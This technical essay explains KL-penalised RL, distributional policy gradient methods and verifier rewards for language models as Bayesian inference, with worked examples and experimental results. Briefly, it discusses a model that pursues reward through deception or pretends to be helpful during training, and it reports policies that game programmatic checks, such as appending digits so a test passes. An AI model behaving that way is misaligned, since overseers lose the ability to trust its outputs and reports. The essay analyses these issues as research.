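This is the *optimality variable* of control as inference, an approach that recasts decision problems as probabilistic inference and includes the KL control of Kappen and Todorov. Despite its name, $O$ is just a coin flip whose odds depend on the response. One can simulate it by sampling a response from the reference model and keeping it if it passes, or with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$ if it fails. The kept responses follow the tilted distribution exactly. This procedure keeps 37% of the failing responses at $\beta=1$ and about one in 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

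The next step is to ask how probable $O=1$ is for a random response from the reference model. For any distribution $q$ that gives every response positive probability,

$$\begin{aligned}
\log P(O=1)&=\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(O=1\,|\,y)\\
&=\log\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(O=1\,|\,y)}{q(y)}\\
&\ge\sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(O=1\,|\,y)}{q(y)}\\
&=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(\mathbb{E}_q[r(y)]-1\big)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(J(q)-1\big).
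\end{aligned}$$

The second line multiplies and divides by $q$. The third uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The result is the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), and the policy that maximises it also maximises $J$. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_\beta)$.

In the toy case with $p=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, $P(O=1)$ is $0.5+0.5\times0.37=0.68$, with logarithm −0.38. Using the reference model as $q$ gives a bound of −0.50, and moving to the tilted distribution closes the gap of 0.12. Korbak and colleagues regard the derivation as an explanation of where the penalty comes from. The KL term appears once the inference problem includes a prior, so it doesn't have to be added separately to restrain the policy.

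### A verdict as evidence

With a learned preference score, $O$ usually doesn't correspond to anything observable. With a verifier, "the response passes" is an observable event with likelihood 1 for a passing response and 0 for a failing one. Conditioning on it gives each passing response probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/p$, which is the filtered model. Sampling many responses from the reference model and deleting the failures leaves responses whose frequencies approach this distribution. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally, for which they multiply the prior by a 0/1 indicator instead of an exponential.

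In RLVR, the observation is only that a program returned 1, not that the response is correct. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which discusses how to use language models safely as predictors. They note that one can condition such a model on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond actually being there.

When $\beta$ is positive, the verdict acts as *soft evidence*, which shifts the odds between two hypotheses without making either certain. The strength of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The tilted distribution multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the implied likelihood ratio is $e^{1/\beta}$.

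Suppose a noisy check accepts 95% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones. An acceptance has a likelihood ratio of $0.95/0.05=19$, so $\beta=1/\log 19$, or about 0.34. The probability that an accepted response is correct is 0.68 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time, 0.95 if it is correct half the time, and 0.019 if it is correct once in a thousand attempts. A check that accepted 19% of correct responses and 1% of wrong ones would have the same likelihood ratio and therefore the same $\beta$, although it would reject far more correct responses.

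In this calculation the reward is true correctness, and $\beta$ accounts for the noise. But training uses only the program's verdict, and a program that accepts a wrong answer once will usually accept it every time. The tilted distribution then upweights that answer by the same factor as the correct ones, whatever the value of $\beta$. So a larger $\beta$ can reflect general distrust of a checker, but it can't separate the wrong responses that the checker accepts from the right ones.

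Resetting the reference model during training can count the same evidence more than once. Two acceptances by checks with independent errors have a likelihood ratio of $19^2=361$, equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.17, but running the same deterministic program twice adds no evidence. Ten rounds of training, each using the previous round's optimum as its reference model, are equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by ten, which treats one verdict as ten independent ones.

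If the verifier is exact, the target under the Bayesian reading is the filtered model, and there is no Bayesian reason to prefer a positive $\beta$. The reason has to come from optimisation, since reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite for any ordinary language model. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B experiment on solution diversity, the coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 correspond to likelihood ratios from $e^{1000}$ down to 28. A ratio of $e^{1000}$ seems unlikely to come from an estimate of a checker's error rate.

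Hubinger and colleagues propose making the correspondence explicit by asking a person how probable it is that an output has some property and using the logarithm of the answer as the reward. For the noisy check above, the rewards would be $\log 0.95=-0.05$ and $\log 0.05=-3.00$. With $\beta=1$, these give the same posterior as a 0/1 reward with $\beta=0.34$. An exact verifier would need a reward of $\log 0$, or minus infinity, for a failure. Their fallback is a bounded reward, which limits how far the update can go. A 0/1 reward limits the update in this way at any positive $\beta$.

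### What the reference model is a belief about

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so one can read its probabilities as beliefs about what text comes next, but not about which response is correct. Suppose the reference model solves an equation by trial and error nine times as often as by algebra, and both methods always pass. The posterior keeps the nine-to-one ratio because passing is not evidence for one method over the other. The ratio may reflect the habits of people who write online, or any fine-tuning before RL.

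With a verifier, the mathematics doesn't require treating the reference model as a prior belief, since the filtered model is just what remains of the reference model's distribution after deleting failures. Treating it as a belief matters for the further claim that we should want this distribution. Korbak (2024) defends that claim on safety grounds in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*. He argues that we will never be certain of having the right reward function, and that human text contains a great deal of information about preferences that nobody wrote into the reward. Staying close to human text could also keep a model's reasoning understandable to people.

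This argument is weak for a formal proof if the proof only needs to be valid. It is stronger when the program checks only the final answer, because the reference model is then the only part of the objective that favours readable reasoning over any other text that ends in the right answer.

### When one correct answer is enough

Someone who needs one proof gains nothing from a distribution over proofs, and it is somewhat odd to choose at random when one already has a good answer. If the aim is ten different solutions, one could reward variety directly, since the reference model's variety may not be the useful kind. The pass@k objective of Matrenok and colleagues partly does this, although it keeps the penalty.

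Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution conveys the model's uncertainty. This argument is somewhat weaker with a verifier, because once every response passes, the spread of probability over them reflects only which correct answer the model tends to write.

The thesis suggests a better reply. Korbak describes alignment as a continual process in which the posterior of one stage becomes the prior of the next. In the toy case, if a later check rejects the first response but accepts the other two, the filtered model's probabilities change from 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 to 0, 0.55 and 0.45. Conditioning the original reference model on both checks at once gives the same result. A policy that always gives the first response can't be updated this way, because it assigns the other two zero probability. A real network would still give them some probability, but perhaps too little for a training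 run ever to sample them. The full posterior is therefore valuable if more training or a stricter check may follow, but much less valuable otherwise.

### When β is tuned for stability

A likelihood should depend on how reliable the evidence is, but practitioners often choose $\beta$ for other reasons. For example, the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used adjusts $\beta$ to hold the KL divergence near a target. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, it computes the relative error between the current divergence and the target, clips this error to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies $\beta$ by one plus 0.1 times the result, so $\beta$ changes by at most 2% per adjustment. The target size of the Bayesian update therefore determines the strength of the evidence, instead of the other way round.

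When the reward comes from a verifier, a controller that adjusts $\beta$ to reach a target KL may never settle. On a prompt where the reference model passes with probability $p$, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference can't exceed $-\log p$, which is 0.69 nats for $p=0.5$. If the target is 1 nat and the policy stays near its optimum, the divergence is always below the target, and the controller keeps halving $\beta$ about every 34 updates.

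Dymetman's proposal to fix the pass rate and compute $\beta$ from it has a similar problem under the Bayesian reading. For a target of 0.9, the odds must rise by a factor of 81 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, but only by a factor of 9 if it passes half the time. The same verdict would therefore count as much stronger evidence when the reference model is weaker. $\beta$ then sets the size of the update and no longer describes the verifier. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view so far offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters.

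### Is RL the wrong frame for language models?

Korbak and colleagues conclude that RL is "not an adequate formal framework" for fine-tuning language models. They note that one can write the penalised objective as plain expected reward only by using the reward $r(y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$. This reward depends on the policy's own parameters, and RL theory gives no reason to choose it.

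They also offer what they call a double dissociation. RL without divergence minimisation leads to degenerate text, and they cite cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Divergence minimisation works well without RL, as in generative distributional control, which minimises forward KL to an explicit target and gets results comparable to those of penalised RL. They infer that penalised RL succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward.

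The first half of this argument is weaker for a verifier, because Korbak and colleagues mostly consider a reward with a single best text. With a verifier, many texts can tie for the highest reward, so the filtered model is among the optima of plain RL.

The second half shows that other methods can work, but RL could still be a good description of the methods that use it. The penalised objective and the reverse KL to the posterior have the same gradients up to a constant factor, so no training run could show which description is right, and the choice between them depends on which is more useful.

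The Bayesian frame helps diagnose failures because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A program that accepts wrong answers defines a bad target. Mroueh's GSM8K run approximated its target badly, ending far from the optimum.

The RL view is more useful than the Bayesian one for thinking about exploration. If the reference model solves a prompt once in a million attempts, the posterior is well defined, but a run that samples a few hundred responses will probably never find one that passes. The RL view is also more natural for a model that takes actions and reacts to their results.

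Korbak and colleagues also mention a regularity that their view does not yet explain. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that during training on human preferences, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For small updates, the tilted distribution does imply such a relation. Expanding the KL cost $\kappa(\mu)$ around the reference pass rate gives

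$$\mu-p\approx\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,\kappa}.$$

At $p=0.5$, raising the pass rate to 0.6 requires a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, as the approximation predicts. But the approximation holds only near the reference model and only for the optimum at each $\beta$, so it doesn't explain why a network should follow the same curve throughout training.

### Trained models as conditioned predictors

Hubinger and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to ask what kind of system fine-tuning produces. A prompt conditions a model on specific text, while a reward could condition it indirectly, on the output meeting some criterion. In their example, the reward is 1 if a cat is in the camera frame and 0 otherwise, and they equate maximising it with conditioning on a cat being there. They describe RL without a penalty as an infinite update, in which the model treats the observation as absolute truth. With a pass-or-fail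 reward, this description fits the limit as $\beta$ approaches 0 but not $\beta=0$ itself.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* uses the term *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* for the idea that a model trained on human feedback is still a predictor, now operating under some condition. The paper warns that the model might instead become an agent that pursues high reward, possibly by deception. For instance, fine-tuning might start from a model that predicts a helpful agent and remove everything except that agent's optimisation process. The paper treats the hypothesis as plausible but uncertain, and suggests that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make it true if Korbak and colleagues' theoretical result holds in practice.

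They see mode collapse as a warning sign. Fine-tuned models often settle on one successful kind of output and stop producing others that are equally good, which the posterior would not do. If trained models differ from the posterior in this way, they may differ in others. Korbak's thesis likewise separates the proven result, that the optimum of the penalised objective is a posterior, from the stronger claim that models trained in practice are best seen as conditioned models.

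Even if a model matched the posterior on every training prompt, that would not determine how it behaves on other prompts, because the posterior formula covers only prompts on which someone computed a reward. Hubinger and colleagues note that training for helpfulness could produce a prediction of a helpful AI or of an AI pretending to be helpful. The two could give identical responses throughout training and differ afterwards.

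### Sampling the posterior without changing the weights

Sampling is an alternative to variational inference for approximating a posterior. With a verifier, the simplest sampler draws responses from the reference model until one passes. If each response passes with probability $p$, this gives an exact sample from the filtered model after $1/p$ attempts on average, which is practical when $p=0.1$ but not when $p=10^{-6}$.

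*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies a more efficient sampler to agents, which take many actions in an environment before they finish. The paper focuses mainly on models available only through a company's interface, so users can't train their weights. The prior is the fixed model's distribution over *trajectories*, the full sequences of actions and results, and the posterior is that distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

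Their method, sequential Monte Carlo, runs $N$ trajectories in parallel. At chosen steps it resamples them, copying promising ones and dropping poor ones. The weights depend on a value function $V(s)$, the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the fixed model's possible continuations from state $s$. For a single pass-or-fail reward at the end, this is the earlier $\log Z$, with the probability of passing from $s$ in place of $p$. At $\beta=0.1$, a trajectory with a 40% chance of success gets about four times as many copies at the first resampling as one with a 10% chance. With the true $V$, the samples converge to the posterior as $N$ grows. Hwang and colleagues instead fine-tune a small open model to predict the remaining reward from past trajectories. They train it on the plain reward rather than the exponential average, and accept some bias.

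The Bayesian reading is harder to apply to agents when the environment is random. Suppose an action succeeds only if a coin lands heads. In a posterior over whole trajectories, the coin lands heads more often than it does in reality, because the reweighting applies to the coin toss as well as to the agent's choices. No trained policy could learn to change the coin's odds. Resampling can imitate this effect in a simulator that allows many parallel attempts, but not where the first attempt has real consequences.

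In the experiments, 15 guided trajectories usually beat the best of 15 independent ones. On SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, guidance raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.616 to 0.673. On TextCraft, a crafting game, it raised Llama-3.2-11B's score from 0.296 to 0.543 but lowered GPT-5.1's from 0.889 to 0.790. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 was already so good at the game that its trajectories varied too little for the value function to learn from, and that resampling then discarded some good attempts.

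They also compared the method with GRPO on SciWorld, using GRPO scores from an earlier paper. With Qwen-2.5-3B as the model for both, 25 guided trajectories beat the GRPO-trained policy. But they scored their method by the highest-reward trajectory in each batch, which is not a typical draw from the posterior. The comparison is therefore better evidence that guided search works than that the samples match GRPO's target distribution.

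## Distributional policy gradient methods

RL with a KL penalty trains a policy toward the tilted distribution without requiring a formula for it. Distributional policy gradient methods start from an explicit formula for the target and train a policy to match it, usually by minimising forward KL. The filtered model can serve as the target directly because forward KL to it is finite.

The target distribution only needs to be specified up to a constant factor. A non-negative function $P(y)$ that specifies it this way, without having to sum to 1, is called an *energy-based model*. Dividing $P(y)$ by $Z=\sum_y P(y)$ gives the target distribution $T(y)=P(y)/Z$. For a verifier with reward $r(y)$, the natural choice is $P(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,r(y)$, and $Z$ is then the reference pass rate $p$. Computing $P$ for a given response takes one pass of the reference model and one run of the verifier.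 Sampling from $T$ is harder, because a language model generates one token at a time and the verifier scores only the finished response.

### Training on importance weights

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, met this problem while modelling sequences from little data. They trained a small recurrent network on a set of strings, then multiplied its probabilities by a factor that favoured global features the network had missed. The product was a better model of the data, but they could not sample from it efficiently. Ordinary supervised training, which the paper calls distillation, is enough when samples from this target distribution are available. Their algorithm, distributional policy gradient (DPG), is for cases where such samples are unavailable.

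Only one part of $\mathrm{KL}(T\|\pi_\theta)$ depends on $\theta$, the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the target. The direction that reduces the divergence is therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)&=\sum_y T(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\\
&=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{T(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\\
&=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big].
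\end{aligned}$$

The second line multiplies and divides by $\pi_\theta$ to apply *importance sampling*, which estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another, each weighted by the ratio of its two probabilities. A response that is twice as probable under the target as under the policy gets a weight of 2. With a single target, $1/Z$ only rescales the learning rate, so the algorithm can omit it.

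The on-policy version samples from the current policy. Parshakova and colleagues found that it had difficulty converging, probably in part because the sampling distribution changed with every update. Their off-policy version samples from a separate *proposal* distribution $q$ and weights each sample $y$ by $P(y)/q(y)$. The proposal stays fixed for many updates, and the current policy replaces it only after becoming better than the proposal at predicting held-out data.

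They tested the off-policy version on random 30-bit strings that contained a fixed pattern. This artificial setting allows exact sampling from the target, so they could compare DPG with distillation. With 500 training strings, DPG made the pattern about 280 times as frequent as in the initial network's output. It also lowered the cross-entropy on test strings by 24%, to 18% above the theoretical minimum. Its cross-entropy was within 2% of distillation's at every training-set size, so importance weighting lost very little compared with sampling the target directly, at least on short strings.

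### The same gradient as REINFORCE, with a different weight

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) compares DPG with REINFORCE term by term. Both methods sample responses and multiply $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ by a weight.

| | REINFORCE | DPG |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to improve | expected reward | forward KL to the target |
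| Weight on a sample | $r(y)$ | $P(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ |
| Does the weight depend on the policy? | no | yes |
| Usual baseline | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r(y)]$ | $Z$ |
| Does the baseline change during training? | yes | no |

With a verifier, the DPG weight is $r(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model and the ratio is 1, so the first DPG update matches the first REINFORCE update up to the factor $1/Z$. Later updates differ because DPG reduces the weight of a passing response when the policy assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does, and increases the weight when the policy assigns it a lower one.

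DPG's update has the form of a policy gradient with the reward $P(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, but Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that it does not maximise the expectation of that reward. When a reward depends on $\theta$, the gradient of its expectation has a second term, the average gradient of the reward itself, which DPG leaves out. Including this term would make the gradient zero, because the expectation of $P(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ is $Z$ for every policy. The KL-penalised reward, $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, also depends on $\theta$, but its second term is zero, so penalised RL can use the ordinary policy gradient.

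The shared form does allow DPG to borrow the baseline from RL. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=0 .$$

Subtracting a constant baseline from every weight leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can make the estimate much less noisy. DPG uses $Z$ as the baseline and can pool estimates of it from the whole run because $Z$ is fixed, unlike the average reward in REINFORCE, which changes as the policy improves. When samples come from a proposal $q$, the term to subtract is $Z\pi_\theta(y)/q(y)$. In controlled text generation, the baseline improved constraint satisfaction and sample efficiency, and made training with small batches more stable.

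### One update by hand

Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and only A and B pass. Then $Z=0.5$, and the filtered model gives the three responses probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Suppose the policy has drifted toward B during training and now gives them probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

The DPG weights $P/\pi_\theta$ are $0.4/0.3=1.33$ for A, $0.1/0.6=0.17$ for B and 0 for C. Subtracting the baseline of 0.5 and dividing by $Z$ gives centred weights of 1.67, −0.67 and −1. If the policy is a softmax with one adjustable number (a *logit*) per response, the expected gradient for each logit is the response's probability times its centred weight. The gradients are $+0.5$, $-0.4$ and $-0.1$, which equal the target probabilities minus the current policy's probabilities.

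The table compares a step of size 1 along this gradient with steps of the same size along the gradients for REINFORCE and for RL with a KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$.

| | A (passes) | B (passes) | C (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Target | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| DPG, change in logit | +0.50 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| DPG, new policy | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| REINFORCE, change in logit | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.09 |
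| REINFORCE, new policy | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| KL penalty, change in logit | +0.064 | +0.002 | −0.066 |
| KL penalty, new policy | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The objectives have different scales, so we can compare the directions of the steps but not their sizes. REINFORCE raises B's probability the most because the policy samples B most often. DPG moves probability from B back to A, and the KL penalty does the same much more weakly. All three make the failing response slightly less likely.

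The example also shows how the baseline helps when an update uses a single sample. Suppose the sampler draws B. Without a baseline, its weight is positive, so the update makes B more likely even though B already has three times its target probability, and only later draws of A would correct this. With the baseline, the weight is negative and the update makes B less likely. Without the baseline, a draw of C would produce no update.

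### Constraints on proportions

Some requirements concern the whole distribution and no single response. A user may want half of all generated biographies to be about women, but no individual biography is right or wrong on this count. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, handle such *distributional* constraints together with *pointwise* ones, which every response must satisfy. They describe each requirement with a feature $\phi_i(y)$ and a desired average. Among all distributions with those averages, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. Its general form is

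$$P(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(y)\Big).$$

For a pointwise constraint the weight $\lambda_i$ goes to infinity, and the target is the filtered model.

To fit the weights $\lambda_i$, the method draws a large batch from the reference model and gives each sample $y$ the importance weight $\exp(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(y))$. Gradient descent then adjusts the $\lambda_i$ until the squared distance between the weighted averages of the features $\phi_i$ and the desired averages is below 0.01.

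For a single yes-or-no feature, $\lambda$ can be calculated directly, without this procedure. The biography model in the paper wrote about women 7.4% of the time. Reaching 50% means multiplying the odds by 12.5, so $\lambda=\log 12.5=2.53$. This gives the tilted distribution with $\phi$ as the reward and $\beta=1/\lambda=0.40$. Requiring 90% of responses to pass a verifier is the same kind of distributional constraint, so Dymetman's proposal to choose a pass rate instead of $\beta$ leads to the same target.

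Khalifa and colleagues also had to change the rule for updating the proposal, because a target built from constraints comes with no held-out data. Their *KL-adaptive* DPG estimates the forward KL from the target to the current policy, using samples from $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=-\log Z+\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\log\frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\Big].$$

It makes the same estimate for $q$ and replaces $q$ with the policy if the policy is closer. For constraints that required a specific word, this converged faster than a fixed proposal. The gain was largest for "Vampire", which appeared in roughly one in 10,000 texts from the original model.

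The main experiments trained GPT-2 on 17 pointwise constraints, based on single words, word lists and classifiers. REINFORCE satisfied them quickly but moved very far from GPT-2 and produced repetitive text. When Khalifa and colleagues used $P(y)$ itself as the reward, the policy produced only a few sequences, and for the "very positive" classifier all 10,000 samples were the same sentence. The penalised method of Ziegler and colleagues had a slightly higher average pass rate than KL-adaptive DPG, but two sentences made up 80% of its samples for the same classifier. The exact optimum of the penalised objective preserves the relative probabilities that the reference model gives to passing texts, so the repetition probably came from poor optimisation rather than from the objective itself.

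KL-adaptive DPG had the best diversity overall, but after 30,000 steps its average pass rate was still rising but below 100%. In the distributional experiments, the share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, short of the 50% target. When the targets were 100% scientists and 50% women, the share about scientists rose from 1.2% to 74.7% and the share about women from 7.4% to 28.8%.

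### Targets that a language model cannot match

Part of the shortfall comes from the way a language model writes. Let $s(h)$ be the probability that the reference model, continuing from a partial response $h$, ends with a response that passes. The filtered model then chooses the next token $v$ with probability

$$\pi^*(v\,|\,h)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\,|\,h)\,\frac{s(hv)}{s(h)} .$$

To reproduce this, the network would have to accurately estimate the chance of success after every partial response. That may be feasible when the constraint is to include a common word, but in a mathematics problem it means estimating after each step how likely the attempt is to succeed. Khalifa and colleagues mention an extreme case in which a hash function accepts or rejects each sentence with even odds. Filtering samples would be easy, but a network could hardly learn to write only accepted sentences.

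To check whether the problem lay in DPG, they drew a million texts from GPT-2 and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", which are exact samples from the target distribution. They held out 500 of these and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. At the lowest loss on the held-out texts, only 56% of the model's outputs contained the word, and higher rates came with overfitting. DPG was therefore not the only cause of the problem. The result doesn't show that 56% is the network's limit, however, since training on more than about 4,100 texts might have raised the figure.

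### A compiler as the check

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, applied the method to a programmatic reward. They trained a GPT-2-sized model on Python functions from GitHub, each under 128 tokens. The reward depended on whether Python's standard library could compile a generated function, which tests syntax but not behaviour. Of the functions the starting model generated, 56% compiled, so $Z=0.56$.

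When the reward was whether the code compiled, REINFORCE quickly raised the pass rate, mainly by writing shorter and simpler functions, which have fewer places for an error. Most were one-liners. When the reward was $P(y)$, which multiplies the compiler's result by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the policy reached perfect compilability by writing essentially one function, a two-line setter for an attribute called `OwnerId`. Among functions that compile, this reward is higher for those with higher probability under the reference model, so always writing the single most probable one maximises it. Rewarding high probability under the reference model is therefore not enough by itself. The KL penalty also contains an entropy bonus, which this reward lacks.

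KL-adaptive DPG was the only method that consistently raised the pass rate while getting closer to the filtered model. The generated functions became only slightly shorter and simpler, and the model predicted held-out code slightly better than before. The comparison did not include RL with a KL penalty, so these experiments show the advantage of an explicit target only over unpenalised RL.

### One target for every prompt

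The compilability experiments generated functions without a prompt. When there are prompts, each has its own target and its own $Z$, so the algorithm can no longer absorb $1/Z$ into the learning rate. Doing so would weight each prompt by its $Z$. With a filtered target, $Z$ is the reference model's success rate, so a prompt it solves 1% of the time would get one fiftieth of the weight of a prompt it solves half the time.

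*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar et al., 2021) introduced conditional DPG to correct this. For each prompt, the algorithm draws $M$ responses from the current policy, estimates $Z$ as the average of $P(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, and divides that prompt's weights by the estimate. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when no response passes.

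One translation task required the model to write English number words as digits in French, such as "2" for "two". Conditional DPG raised the share of translations that did so from 0.6% to about 70%, with almost no loss of translation quality. REINFORCE learned to append all the digits to the end of each translation, which passed the program's check but ruined the text. The method of Ziegler and colleagues stayed too close to the original model to improve, although this may be partly due to its adaptive $\beta$, because keeping the divergence low also keeps the pass rate low.

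In a code task where the prompt was a Python function signature, the share of completions that compiled rose from about 40% to about 65%. Replacing the separate estimates of $Z$ for each prompt with one running average made little difference on this task, but considerably hurt performance on a summarisation task that required factually consistent names. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues attribute this to $Z$ varying less between prompts for code than for summaries. RLVR training sets mix easy and nearly impossible problems, so they are probably closer to the summarisation case.

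Separate estimates add noise. At the start of training with a filtered target, the ideal weight $T(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ is $1/p$ for a passing response and 0 for a failing one. Its variance is $1/p-1$, which is 1 for $p=0.5$ and 999 for $p=0.001$. Estimating $Z$ from the same small group hides this problem without solving it. With eight samples and $p=0.001$, more than 99% of groups contain no pass and provide no learning signal. If one response passes, the estimate of $Z$ is $1/8$ and the response gets a weight of 8 instead of the ideal 1,000. In expectation, a prompt then contributes in proportion to its pass@8, so the hardest prompts still contribute very little.

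Since $Z$ depends only on the reference model and the verifier, one could estimate it once from a large stored set of reference samples. This removes the bias, but a rare pass would then produce a very large update. For a filtered target, $Z$ is the reference pass rate, so the estimate also measures how hard a prompt is. Kim and colleagues likewise estimate pass rates from the partition function, and a trainer could use such estimates to choose training prompts.

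### Other measures of distance

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, separate the choice of target from the choice of divergence. An *f-divergence* is defined by a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. If the target gives every response positive probability,

$$D_f(\pi_\theta\,\|\,T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T}\Big[f\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{T(y)}\Big)\Big].$$

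The function $-\log t$ gives forward KL and $t\log t$ gives reverse KL. Their main theorem is that for any such divergence,

$$\nabla_\theta D_f(\pi_\theta\,\|\,T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[f'\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{T(y)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big].$$

The resulting algorithm, f-DPG, is REINFORCE with $-f'(\pi_\theta/T)$ as the weight. When the divergence is reverse KL and the target $T$ is the tilted distribution, it reduces to the policy gradient for the KL penalty, up to the factor $\beta$. KL-penalised RL and DPG are therefore both special cases of f-DPG.

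The table shows the weights for the three responses in the worked example, where B is overrepresented and C fails. Here, Jensen–Shannon divergence is the sum of the KL divergences from the policy and the target to their average. The reverse KL row omits constants that a baseline would remove.

| Divergence | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $T/\pi_\theta$ | 2.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
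| Reverse KL | $\log(T/\pi_\theta)$ | 0.98 | −1.10 | $-\infty$ |
| Total variation | $+0.5$ if $T>\pi_\theta$, else $-0.5$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log(1+T/\pi_\theta)-\log 2$ | 0.61 | −0.41 | −0.69 |

Forward KL weights have no upper limit, so one rare response can dominate a batch. The reverse KL weight on a failing response is infinite, so reverse KL can't be used with a filtered target. Total variation weights don't depend on the size of the mismatch, so updates remain just as large when the policy has nearly reached the target. Jensen–Shannon weights never fall below $-\log 2$ and grow only logarithmically.

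Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on 13 tasks, mostly with GPT-2. For texts that had to contain a given word, forward KL did worse than every other usable divergence, even when the result was measured in forward KL. They suspect that the high variance of the forward KL weights is the cause, but this remains unclear, because larger batches reduced the variance without closing the gap. Forward KL also lagged with a target that the network could represent exactly. For a sentiment score with a tilted target at $\beta=0.1$, reverse KL reached the highest score but the lowest diversity, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. The ranking stayed the same in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. α-DPG, which Kruszewski and colleagues apply to proofs in Lean, belongs to the same family and interpolates between forward and reverse KL.

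These experiments mostly involved short texts, and it isn't obvious that the results carry over to long reasoning. The weight $T/\pi_\theta$ is a ratio of whole-response probabilities, so differences between the policy and the reference model multiply across tokens. An average difference of 0.01 nats per token changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 tokens. Weights based on logarithms are much less affected.

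### Explicit targets in group-based RL

Qu, Wang and colleagues (*Listwise Policy Optimization*, 2026) avoid the sum over all possible responses by defining a target only over the group of responses sampled for a prompt. They give every response in the group equal probability at the moment of sampling. They show that the first policy-gradient step of GRPO and similar methods is a reverse-KL step toward an implicit target, $w_k\propto e^{R_k/\tau}$, where $R_k$ is the reward of response $k$ and the temperature $\tau$ comes from how each method scales its advantages.

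If two of eight responses pass, GRPO's temperature is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, 0.43, and the two passing responses together have 77% of the target's probability. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has a temperature of 1 and gives them 48%. MaxRL, which divides by the average reward, gives them 95%. MaxRL is also closely related to conditional DPG. On the first update from the reference model with a filtered target, dividing by the estimate of $Z$ and subtracting a baseline of 1 gives exactly the MaxRL advantage, $(R_k-\bar R)/\bar R$, where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward.

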